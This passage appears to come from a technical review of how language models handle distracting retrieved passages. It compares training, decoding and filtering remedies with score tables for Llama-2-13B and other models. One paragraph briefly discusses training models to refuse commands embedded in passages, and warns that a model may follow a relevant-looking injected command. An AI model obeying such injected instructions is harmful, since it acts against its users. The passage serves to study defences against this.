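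The table shows average scores over three datasets (Natural Questions, 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA), calculated from the results for each.

| Training of Llama-2-13B | No passage | Top search result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 42.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 | 37.9 |
| Questions without passages | 48.7 | 58.2 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Questions with top search results | not tested | 60.7 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
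| Questions with mixed passages | not tested | 60.9 | 50.5 | 48.4 |

When given a random passage, the model trained on mixed passages scored almost as well (48.4) as the model trained and tested without passages (48.7). Unlike the inference filter, training kept the benefit of good passages. Compared with training on top search results alone, training on the mixture made little difference when the passage was the top result, but added 3.1 points when it was random.

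About three quarters of the improvement over the untrained model came from practice on the same kind of question. With a random passage, training on questions without any passages raised the score from 37.9 to 46.0, and the mixture added another 2.4 points. A developer who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly credit the mixture with all 10.5 points. Practice may help because it makes the right answer more likely to begin with, so a passage has to shift the probabilities further to change the model's answer.

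It is less certain that the training carries over to other tasks. Yoran and colleagues trained a model on 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA and tested it on the 120 questions in Bamboogle. With random passages, it scored 43.6, compared with 29.8 for a model trained without passages and 39.5 for the untrained model. With top search results, it scored 64.7, below the untrained model's 68.0. These differences are rough because the test set is small, but they suggest that narrow training can reduce general ability somewhat.

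Random passages differ in length, topic and resemblance to the question, so it is hard to use them to work out how much distraction a model should be trained on. Yang and colleagues' arithmetic benchmark, GSM-DC, offers finer control. As Kukreja and colleagues describe it, the benchmark represents a problem as a graph of quantities that depend on one another and adds a chosen number of irrelevant quantities of the same type. Adding them doesn't change the right answer. A researcher could, for example, train a model on problems with up to five irrelevant quantities and test it on problems with ten, to find out whether it has learnt to identify the relevant quantities or only to handle as many irrelevant ones as it saw in training.

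Teaching a model to ignore a useless passage also requires different examples from teaching it to refuse commands in the passage, which is the aim of the training on ranked instructions that Wallace and colleagues proposed. A passage about the wrong actor contains no request, so a model could rank every instruction correctly and still give the wrong name. British spelling in a report isn't a request either. Conversely, a model that has learnt to use relevant passages may be more willing to follow a command inside one if the command looks relevant.

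### Needs, costs and tests

None of the five studies that tested these remedies included a model released after early 2024, so the gains may be quite different for the strongest current models.

| Remedy | What it needs | Extra cost | Main risk | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference filter | A second, smaller model | Two answers per question and a check | Rejects useful passages | Llama 2 (13B and 70B), questions with retrieved passages (Yoran and colleagues) |
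| Rewriting the prompt | A model that can copy and edit reliably | Generating the text to keep | Deletes or alters useful text | Llama-2-70B-chat, factual questions with hints, comments on arguments, arithmetic (Weston and Sukhbaatar) |
| Contextual calibration | Probabilities of the possible answers | One short measurement per prompt | Removes a justified preference for common answers | GPT-2 and GPT-3, classification, facts, extracting details (Zhao and colleagues) |
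| Strong-prior extrapolation | Logits, and a split between instruction and other text | A second run for every token | Amplifies errors if $\alpha$ is too high | Eleven models including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, four tasks with strong priors (Douglas and colleagues) |
| Context-aware decoding | Logits, and a document to trust | A second run for every token | Strengthens false or irrelevant text | OPT, GPT-Neo, LLaMA and FLAN-T5, summaries and conflicting facts (Shi, Han and colleagues) |
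| Training on mixed passages | Model weights and questions with known answers | A few hours on one processor | May lower performance on other tasks | Llama-2-13B, questions with retrieved passages (Yoran and colleagues) |
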